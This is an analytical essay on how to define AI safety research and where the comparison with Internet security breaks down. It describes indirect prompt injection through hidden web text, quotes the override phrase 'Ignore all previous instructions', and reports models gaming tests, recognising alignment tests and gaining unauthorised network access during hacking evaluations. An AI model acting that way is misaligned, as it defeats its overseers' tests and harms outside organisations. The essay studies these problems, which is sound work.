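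The main objection is that experts are scarce and some work can only be done at an AI company. Interpretability researchers often need a model's internal numbers, and only the developer can see attacks on all its customers at once. A small clinic could not hire a specialist and would have to buy the service or rely on its supplier. These are good reasons to keep some researchers at the developers, but the hospital still needs someone who can notice a failure and switch the assistant off.

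Such jobs would probably resemble incident response more than research. Hospital staff can restrict what an AI assistant may do and report its mistakes, but only the developer can change what its training rewards. If the assistant has learned to tell doctors what they want to hear, every hospital that uses it will have the same problem.

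## If AI is in everything, what can AI safety research be about?

A hospital employee who restricts what an AI assistant may do, a researcher who studies the inside of a neural network and an auditor of hiring software could all say that they work on AI safety. Whether they work in the same field depends on the field's object, meaning what its questions are about. Researchers have proposed at least five objects for AI safety, and three cases help to compare them.

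In the first case, a hotel chain uses a program to rank job applicants. The program learned from the chain's past hiring decisions and marks women down because earlier managers hired few of them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a similar tool, which penalised CVs containing the word "women's".

In the second, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the user's recent emails to a stranger. The assistant receives the request and the page as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that such an attack could make Amazon's Q assistant produce a link that, when clicked,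 sent the user's chat history to an attacker.

In the third, a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes automatic tests. The model learns to write programs that recognise the test questions and return the expected answers without doing the task, so a customer who runs one on real data gets nonsense.

### All harm from AI

The broadest answer is that AI safety covers every kind of harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Safety Conception. On this view, a project belongs to the field "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and use of AI. All three cases qualify, but some ethical questions about AI do not, such as whether a company has any right to make certain decisions about people, even good ones.

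Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would accept this definition but do not follow it in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with risks to human existence. Other researchers defined it by "long-term and long-tail risks", meaning rare disasters. People in the field often treated work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. These quotations show that prominent people and organisations define the field narrowly, but they can't show how common this is, because the philosophers chose them.

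The philosophers judge a definition by whether it explains why existing research belongs together and whether using it would reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training data contained both. Methods such as interpretability also work the same way whether the harm is large or small.

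Their argument on the second test is close to arithmetic. Let $P$ be the set of all projects that might reduce harm from AI, $C$ the projects aimed at catastrophes, and $h(p)$ the harm that project $p$ would prevent. Because $C$ is part of $P$,

$$\max_{p \in P} h(p) \ge \max_{p \in C} h(p)$$

A research community that considers every project can therefore do at least as well as one that considers only projects to prevent catastrophes. If those projects prevent the most harm, the broader community will choose them too, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that other projects prevent more.

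But nobody knows $h$. An auditor can count how many applicants a hiring tool unfairly rejected last year, but two experts may differ a thousandfold on how much a project reduces the risk of extinction. A committee comparing the two might favour the harm it can count, or whichever expert makes the most alarming guess. Setting aside some money for catastrophic risks could be a sensible precaution against such mistakes, though it would be wasteful if the committee knew everything.

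A bigger difficulty is that once nearly all software contains AI, harm from AI will include failed brakes, wrong drug doses and bank fraud, each of which already has its own experts. Public health has an equally broad aim and is still a recognisable field, but its researchers share methods, such as tracing how a disease spreads through a population. The Safety Conception deliberately requires no common method.

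The linguist Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text. She is right about the label, but safety researchers can still study the few language models that many products now run on, because a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of products.

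### A branch of safety engineering

A second answer keeps the broad aim and adds the method of safety engineers, who list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is and change the system's design or use to reduce the risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a literature review to argue that AI safety extends this tradition.

The review searched two academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life such as design or use. This gave 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. Screening by title and abstract, and then by full text, left 383.

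The reviewers sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or a corrupted image that a program misclassifies. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a model made a decision. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers on extinction. Kasirzadeh, one of the reviewers, adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

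Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search method partly explains this result. The word "robust" brings in a lot of research on making classifiers more accurate, while the databases leave out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss loss of control, a gap they acknowledge. Their search also ended before most of the recent growth in safety preprints. The review is good evidence that a large body of practical safety research exists apart from the debate about extinction, but weak evidence about what share of all safety research it makes up.

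All three cases fit the reviewers' categories. The hiring tool is a case of designers specifying the wrong goal, the hidden text is an adversarial attack, and gaming the tests falls under weak control, which also includes RLHF. But the reviewers excluded papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI, so a study of a single hiring program might not have been among the 383 papers they included.

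Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that some central questions in AI safety are not engineering questions. Philosophers study whether a very capable AI system would have reasons to seek power, and lawyers study whether governments should license large models. Safety engineers also have no record of accidents involving machines that pursue their own goals. Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by saying that aircraft inspection improved over decades as engineers learned from failures. That answer assumes developers can survive and repair AI's failures in the same way.

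Safety engineers study safety as a property of many different systems, so the spread of AI would give them more work but not necessarily a single field. Engineers who work on lift safety and aircraft safety have different training, regulators and journals. AI would probably become a chapter in each group's textbooks, with a smaller group working on the methods they all need.

### Accidents and attacks

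Both of these answers group accidents with attacks. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) want to separate them, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks.

They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob that could be altered by noise on the line or by an attacker. A checksum, like the one in Saltzer and colleagues' file transfer, lets Bob detect changes caused by noise. But an attacker who changes the message can also compute a new checksum, so Bob won't notice the change. To let Bob detect an attacker's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

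Qi and colleagues describe the same difference as one between average and worst cases. Let $L(\theta, x)$ be the harm that a model with settings $\theta$ does when it receives input $x$. Safety researchers usually try to reduce the average harm over the range of inputs $D$ that the model normally meets, while security researchers try to reduce the harm from the worst input anyone could find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_x \; L(\theta, x)$$

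If one web page in a million happens to confuse an assistant, the average harm is tiny. But an attacker who knows what such a page looks like can show one to every visitor's assistant.

Under this division, the hiring tool is a safety problem and the hidden text is a security problem. According to both papers, though, the two categories overlap. The hidden text is an attack, but it harms the user, which safety researchers also want to prevent. The attack works because the assistant trusts whatever it reads, and Lin and colleagues count excessive trust as a safety flaw.

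Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security together but name both, because people who hear only "safety" tend to forget attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had safety rules for medical devices but found in 2014 that it needed separate guidance on cybersecurity. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model contains the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. NSF had long funded security separately from reliability, and it excluded defence against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems. DARPA funded that research through a separate programme.

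The model that games its tests is harder to place. Nobody is attacking anything, so it counts as a safety problem, and Qi and colleagues list this kind of behaviour, known as reward hacking, under safety. But average-case reasoning fails here. Suppose that only one in a million of the programs a model might write would exploit a flaw in the tests. A training run that tries ten million programs will produce about ten of them on average, and the chance of producing none is only

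$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005$$

When a program passes its tests by exploiting a weakness in them, the reward makes such programs more common. Training therefore finds weaknesses in the tests much as an attacker would, although nobody intends any harm. Test writers have to plan for the worst case, as security engineers do. Sorting problems by intention helps decide who is to blame, but it can lead researchers to choose the wrong methods.

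Once AI is everywhere, security researchers will still have attackers to study, as they did when computers spread. But research on unintended failures would be hard to tell apart from ordinary safety engineering.

### Loss of control

A fourth group of researchers thinks the field exists to stop AI systems from escaping human control and perhaps causing human extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the worry in an interview, *Defining Intelligence* (2017). He said a very competent machine could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone, if it had an objective whose solution people turned out not to want. In an example he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone asks a machine to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers always produce more digits, so a sufficiently capable machine would turn the whole planet into computers. It would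 also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because that would end the calculation.

The best argument for treating this as a separate field is that other safety engineers do not study faults that resist correction. A crack in a bridge stays where it is while the inspector looks for it, whereas a model that can detect safety tests might behave well only during them, which is a more serious version of the third case. The field would exclude the hiring tool, and would include the hidden text only if it gave an attacker control of a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

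David Krueger, a founding research director at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, belongs to this group. Krueger (2026), in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls that its members adopted the name "AI safety" in about 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their subject respectable by widening it to include problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. This partly worked, but "AI safety" stopped meaning what people worried about extinction wanted it to mean, so they promoted the name "AI *existential* safety". When Krueger arrived at the institute, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher and not an AI existential safety researcher.

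Krueger thinks the wider name also hurt the field politically. Early safety work on language models dealt largely with racial and gender bias, which made it easier for the Trump administration and technology companies to dismiss the whole subject, including worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, as "wokeness". He is not sure how well this tactic worked, but says it led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

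This is one participant's memory, not a documented history. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that the concern with catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", but they regard the narrow meaning as an arbitrary limit, while Krueger regards the broad one as a dilution. Which meaning came first cannot settle which is better, since a definition adopted for tactical reasons may still be a good one.

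Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the narrow meaning of AI safety mainly because of how it classifies research on existing models. If two papers reported the same experiment, only the one whose introduction mentioned future catastrophes would count as AI safety. The people who write such introductions already share that worry, so in practice the definition excludes others. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that people who doubt predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general.

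On this account, AI safety research keeps a distinct subject even if AI is in everything. A washing machine that contains a neural network raises no question about loss of control, so the field would not grow to include all of engineering. The account's weakness is that it depends on a forecast. If systems capable of escaping control never appear, research on them could end up addressing a problem that nobody has, as research on secure quality of service did on the public Internet.

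### Building bridges that stay up

The last answer is that AI safety doesn't need a subject of its own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the Internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model.

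Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The criminal may use AI to search social media for personal details and write a persuasive message. Each request is harmless in itself, and a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. Training a model to refuse such requests would therefore block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

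Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone lets it run a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, then ruled out the collision with better measurements.

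The hiring tool matters a great deal on this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider entrenched discrimination more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they explain why companies may not fix such discrimination unprompted. Makers of self-driving cars with poor safety records have lost business, because a crash is easy to blame on the car. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and social media companies have arguably paid less attention to safety. A hiring tool is more like social media, because a rejected applicant rarely finds out why. The pressure to fix it would have to come from courts and auditors rather than customers.

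Ordinary security practice already offers a partial remedy for the hidden text, which is to give a program no more access than its task requires. Hidden text can't make an assistant email a stranger if the assistant has no way to send email.

The third case, deception by AI, is the hardest for them. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. But the paperclip example assumes that a bad system will fail its early trials, and a model that games its tests will pass them. Customers who would soon notice software that returns nonsense might not notice a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a trial, and Anthropic's audit suggested that models sometimes do recognise one. Somebody has to work out how to build tests that a model can't recognise, and that is a research subject even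 if its results end up in ordinary engineering.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and describe alignment as one of many defences. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, the most neglected defence, and they want institutions to reform so that they can provide it. They therefore disagree with alignment researchers mainly about how much protection alignment can give.

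Russell reaches a similar conclusion about the field, though his view of the danger is almost the opposite. He considers the control problem serious, and in the 2017 interview he wondered why his colleagues did not ask how to make the results of their work beneficial. He has remarked that civil engineers have no separate field for building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. He means that AI researchers should likewise regard a system that people can't control as failed AI.

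In *If We Succeed*, Russell proposes to achieve this by changing how developers build AI. At present they give a system a fixed objective. He would make the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. Suppose a household robot's program estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants a pile of old papers thrown away, which would be worth 10 to the owner, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner would regret it, which would be worth −10. Throwing the papers away at once is worth

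$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

on average. If the robot first lets the owner stop it, the bad outcome disappears and the average rises to $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. A robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation assumes that the owner knows what is in the pile, which is less likely when the task is a long program or a business plan.

Civil engineering only partly supports the idea that no specialists are needed. Wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940, four months after it opened, and engineers tested models of later long bridges in wind tunnels. In 1967 the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River fell because of a crack in a single steel bar, killing 46 people, and the US government then introduced national rules for inspecting bridges. All bridge engineers now try to prevent such collapses, but they rely on specialists in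 wind, metal fatigue or inspection.

### Which accounts still leave a distinct field?

The table shows how each account treats the three cases and whether it would still define a separate field if nearly all software contained AI.

| Account | Hiring tool that discriminates | Assistant tricked by hidden text | Model that games its tests | Still a distinct field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harm from AI | Included | Included | Included | Barely, since it would cover most harm from software |
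| Safety engineering | Included | Included | Included | Yes, but as safety engineering in general |
| Unintended failure, with attacks left to security | Included | Belongs to security | Included | Security does; safety merges with engineering |
| Loss of control | Excluded | Excluded, unless a catastrophe could follow | Included as an early sign | Yes, if the danger is real |
| No separate object | Left mostly to courts, regulators and employers | Left to ordinary security | Left to developers | No |

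The accounts disagree most about the hiring tool. Its central problem is that a program copies the prejudice in past decisions. Simple statistical formulas do this too, and employment lawyers and statisticians were studying the problem long before language models existed and would continue to study it if nobody called it AI safety.

Test gaming by AI models is the strongest candidate for a distinct subject of safety research. Four of the accounts include it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception important even though they call it engineering. It doesn't depend on how far AI has spread or on what counts as AI. It can happen wherever training rewards a measurement in place of what people want, just as fatigue can happen in any metal part that bends repeatedly. Researchers could therefore study it in a hospital assistant, a trading program and a robot without studying everything else about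 hospitals, markets and robots.

A field defined this way would be much smaller than the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini want, and they would have a practical reason to object. A field's boundaries affect who gets its grants, who speaks at its conferences and whom governments consult. People who audit hiring tools would still have their work, but they might lose their place in discussions that officials and funders label "AI safety".

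## Where does the comparison with the Internet fail?

Internet security could be a poor guide to the future of AI safety because the two differ in six ways. First, AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested. Internet engineers rarely had to worry about this with their equipment, since a router that drops packets in the laboratory will also drop them in use. The other differences are where the threat comes from, whether people can recover from a failure, who owns the technology, how far its users can protect themselves, and how fast it changes.

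### When the threat is the model itself

Most of the Internet's security problems came from people. The malicious user in Anderson's 1972 study, the student who released the worm and the thief who robbed Celer Bridge's customers all pursued their own aims through machines that had none. A misaligned model can do harm without any such person behind it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks this difference is smaller than it looks. He made his case in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional. The philanthropist doubts that security needs to be a separate topic in computer science, since programmers already have to stop their programs from misbehaving. The professional answers with a calculation.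 A program that takes in one kilobyte of data has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, the chance that a random input is one of these is

$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

Even if it received a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands it may still find a bad input.

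The professional adds that "the optimization part" matters more than "the 'adversary' part". Any process that selects strongly for particular results can reach states its designers never imagined, as happens when a model learns during training to game its tests.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to remove assumptions instead of blocking one imagined attack after another. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt it, but then the computer has to store the key, which a thief may also find. A better design stores only a one-way digest of each password, which lets the computer check a password but not recover one. Yudkowsky thought it unreasonable to expect this kind of thinking from every programmer. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional explains that the builder of a simple Internet system can look up the usual defences,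 while the builder of a new kind of system has to invent them. If that is right, engineers can make a safety problem part of their ordinary work only after somebody has found a good defence for them to look up.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that machine learning is not like security. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin it, but swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage. Researchers can also join parts of different models or double a model's size, and the result usually works. More importantly, developers training a model to have good values usually have no adversary. A filter that stops 99 per cent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that work. The training process does not adapt in this way, so a method that produces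 good values 99 per cent of the time will go on doing so.

Pope allowed for two exceptions. Users do attack finished models with clever prompts, and a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary. He took the second as a reason to avoid creating such a model, and thought developers could do so without treating all of training as a contest, just as parents raise good children without trying to prove that no failure is possible.

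Pope is right that training does not plot against anyone, but Yudkowsky's argument does not need a plotter. When the reward is flawed, more training finds more of its flaws. Pope's 99 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds. If companies train fifty powerful models and the method fails independently on 1 per cent of them, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

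Pope also wrote in 2023 that the attacks on ChatGPT came from its users, not from the model. That distinction is harder to maintain with later models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it Internet access, Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the task was to break into something. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the model had hostile aims, but the people affected still had to deal with an intrusion that no human had directed.

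In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) disagree with Pope about the value of the comparison. They draw six parallels between security and AI safety, some of which hold better than others.

| Security problem | AI problem | How well the parallel holds |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error lets an attacker's data act as instructions | A model follows instructions hidden in a user's text | Well, but memory-safe languages prevent the first, and ordinary language has no such rule |
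| Attackers search for unknown flaws in software | Users search for prompts that get round safeguards | Well, since attacks are cheap and defences expensive in both |
| Engineers added security to routing after building the Internet | Developers add safety training after a model has learned from text | Partly, because a company can train a new model but nobody can rebuild the Internet |
| A network announces false routes to attract traffic | A model earns its reward without doing the task | Poorly, because registries record who holds an address, but no registry records what people want |
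| Malicious software behaves well on a test machine | A model behaves well in a test | Partly, because a programmer wrote the software's disguise |
| Spacecraft software needs extreme care and mathematical checks | Very capable AI needs proof that it is safe | Poorly so far, because nobody can state exactly what to prove |

The comparison with Internet security is closest when a person is attacking the model and weaker when the model itself is the problem. Even then, security researchers' habit of planning for the worst case is useful.

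### One chance or many

Whether a 39 per cent chance of one misaligned model is tolerable depends on whether people could recover from the failure. The Internet survived the 1988 worm and the YouTube hijack, and engineers learned from both. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), when an ordinary security system fails, someone loses money or privacy, or occasionally their life, and the engineers can try again. The paper puts failures of narrow AI, which does one kind of task, at the same level. But it argues that a single failure of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could kill everyone, so "learning from failure is not an option". Developers could not release an unfinished version to a few volunteers and wait for reports of faults, as software companies do.

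Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also held that every security system eventually fails. Together, the two claims make catastrophe certain once someone builds a superintelligence, but the second is stronger than their evidence. If $p_t$ is the chance of failure in year $t$, the chance of never failing is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_t)$$

If the risk of failure stays at 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through twenty years without one is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. A long list of picked locks and forged signatures doesn't show which case applies to AI, because people could live with those failures and had little reason to spend enormous sums on preventing them.

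Engineers can make software much more reliable by spending more on it. Williams-King and colleagues report that ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, while NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 a line, to get the rate down to 0.01 in a program of 400,000 lines. That is about four errors in the whole program instead of at least 6,000. Even so, software errors have destroyed space missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. NASA's engineers also knew what their program was supposed to do, and nobody can yet specify this for a general-purpose AI.

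The contrast also overstates how well engineers repaired the Internet. They left many known flaws in place, and the Internet survived more because no single failure did unlimited damage than because they repaired it quickly. Buffer overflows, a type of memory error, let the worm in, and memory errors were still the largest class of flaws at Microsoft thirty years later. Many networks still let out packets with forged sender addresses, a quarter of a century after the IETF recommended filtering them. AI companies have been slow too. According to Williams-King and colleagues, from September 2022 to July 2024 users could often override the instructions given to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

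So far the same has been true of AI. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on Internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October, about two months after reporting the incident, it could resume most of its testing. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can also withdraw it within days, much faster than anyone has ever repaired BGP. But it cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so some mistakes with AI are irreversible long before superintelligence.

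These recoveries provide little evidence about Yampolskiy's claim because they involved systems that people could still switch off. If he is right, engineers can't learn from failure as they usually do. Bridge builders learned about wind from a bridge that collapsed, but the builders of a superintelligence would need to understand comparable dangers before a failure.

### A few owners

PCCW could have stopped the YouTube hijack, but nobody could order it to check its customers' routes. Frontier models belong to a few companies, and each can change its model for all its customers at once. A government that wants a new safeguard has to persuade or compel perhaps half a dozen firms, rather than 80,000 networks. Routing security stayed a separate specialism partly because the Internet has no owner, and that condition doesn't hold for frontier models.

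AI is harder for outsiders to study than the Internet because companies own the models. Anyone could read the drafts of TLS 1.3 and attack them, and RIPE NCC reconstructed the YouTube hijack from data that networks share. An outsider who wants to know how well a company controls its models has to ask the company.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers ask an AI company for access. The review, written for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed Anthropic's claim that in July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

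Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider with only the public version would have been too optimistic.

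Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small, had close social ties to the companies and had only powers that Anthropic could take back. METR had disclosed the social ties itself. The comparison with banks omits the important fact that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

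Wider access for evaluators does not necessarily let readers check their conclusions. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and removing the evidence may even be good for safety, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

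Concentrated ownership can also make some studies possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. No researcher could get every network on the Internet to cooperate like this. But this depends on the companies' consent. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to help develop good practice that could later inform standards, not impose requirements.

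The owners' control also weakens over time. AISI found that two models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even if every leading company adopted a safeguard, people could soon download a similarly capable model without it.

On balance, AI's ownership by a few companies makes safety measures easier to impose but harder to check. It also makes safety research more likely to be absorbed, though by those companies' staff rather than by engineering as a whole.

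### Protecting a hospital from a model it cannot inspect

Encryption spread because the computers at either end could protect themselves without trusting the network between them. In the file transfer example from the end-to-end argument, the two computers can quickly check the file by comparing checksums. A hospital that uses an AI assistant is in a weaker position because medical advice has no comparable check. A doctor can quickly see whether the assistant has copied a date of birth correctly, but checking a diagnosis may take as long as making one.

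The hospital usually controls the assistant with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. But the model receives both as one text. Williams-King and colleagues describe how, in 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing assistant for its hidden instructions, and it replied that they were confidential and then quoted them. In 2024 OpenAI began training its models to prioritize such instructions, but users kept finding ways around them.

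The hospital could instead run a downloadable model on its own computers, though that model would be some months behind the best. The hospital would then have all of the model's billions of internal numbers, but even specialists can't yet reliably read a model's aims from them.

The best reply is that the hospital may not need to inspect the model, just as people who use TLS never inspect routers. The hospital could limit the harm by giving the assistant access to one patient's record at a time, preventing it from sending email, and requiring a nurse to approve every change. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, and it works whether the model is misaligned or deceived.

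Recent accidents show that such barriers are useful but fail easily. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real Internet, and a working barrier would have prevented all four incidents.

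The developer was also much better placed than any customer to discover what had happened. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It found the fourth only after noticing that the search had missed some records, which it was gathering to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of Internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar severity. A hospital can see only its own records, so it might never learn that the same assistant had misbehaved elsewhere.

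Deployers can therefore limit the damage a model does, and that may be enough where the work is easy to check. But they can't correct the model, and the barriers become harder to maintain as deployers give it more to do, because a nurse who has to approve a thousand changes a day, for example, will probably stop reading them.

### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that considers this may still behave as it would in real use, but good behaviour in the test no longer shows that it would behave well outside it.

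Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, because at that rate the chance of seeing nothing would be only

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 100 tests are informative, and the limit rises tenfold, to about 3 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit. The developer may not know which case applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

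Security researchers have met a similar problem. They often run suspicious software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can pause and examine. Williams-King and colleagues explain that malicious programs check for signs of a virtual machine, such as a very small hard drive or an unusual number of processor cores, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Much of the ransomware written by Russian groups also stays inactive on a computer with a Russian keyboard. Researchers responded by making their test machines more realistic and watching software on ordinary computers.

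Car regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers in the United States discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Developers can likewise monitor their models in use, which should work well for common faults such as flattery. It works badly for a fault that would appear only when the model had a rare chance to do serious damage, because developers would detect it too late to prevent the damage.

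Volkswagen's engineers and the people who wrote ransomware also knew what they had built. A model can learn to recognise tests without any developer intending it, so there may be nobody to question. To build a convincing test, researchers have to work out which clues the model relies on, remove them and check that it hasn't found others. This is skilled work, and each new model may require more of it.

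### Decades or months

The Internet spread over decades, which gave its engineers time to secure it. Encryption alone took about 25 years to reach nearly every Web page. AI could move much faster because it now does some of the work of improving AI.

How much faster is uncertain, even to people who can see a company's private data. METR found that much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

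One difficulty is that a large speed-up in some tasks may hardly show in the whole. If AI makes a share $f$ of research work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

If coding is 40 per cent of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.6 times as fast. If AI does the same for 90 per cent of the work, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. A laboratory could therefore see little acceleration for years and then a lot in a short time, as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

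Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that safety should not depend on correctly guessing how fast an AI system will improve. He proposed that the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer had approved its progress so far. Like the password digests, this removes an assumption. Its weakness is economic, because a company that stops to check pays for the delay while everyone shares the safety benefit. Networks that filter forged packets face a similar problem.

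Fast progress makes it harder for safety methods to become routine practice, because that takes time. The TLS 1.3 protocol took four years and 28 drafts, and RLHF took about six years to become standard. A safety method developed for one generation of models may not suit the next. But AI can also speed up safety research, and a company can give every user a safer model overnight. That would help most with safety problems where success is easy to check.

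### Which differences matter most

Web encryption and memory safety became part of ordinary engineering because specialists built tools that engineers could use without understanding them, and because failures were fairly easy to detect. For example, a compiler rejects a faulty program, and a browser rejects a false certificate. The differences between AI and the Internet matter to the extent that they remove these advantages.

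| Rank | Difference | Effect on the prediction that AI safety will be absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models recognise tests | Strongly against |
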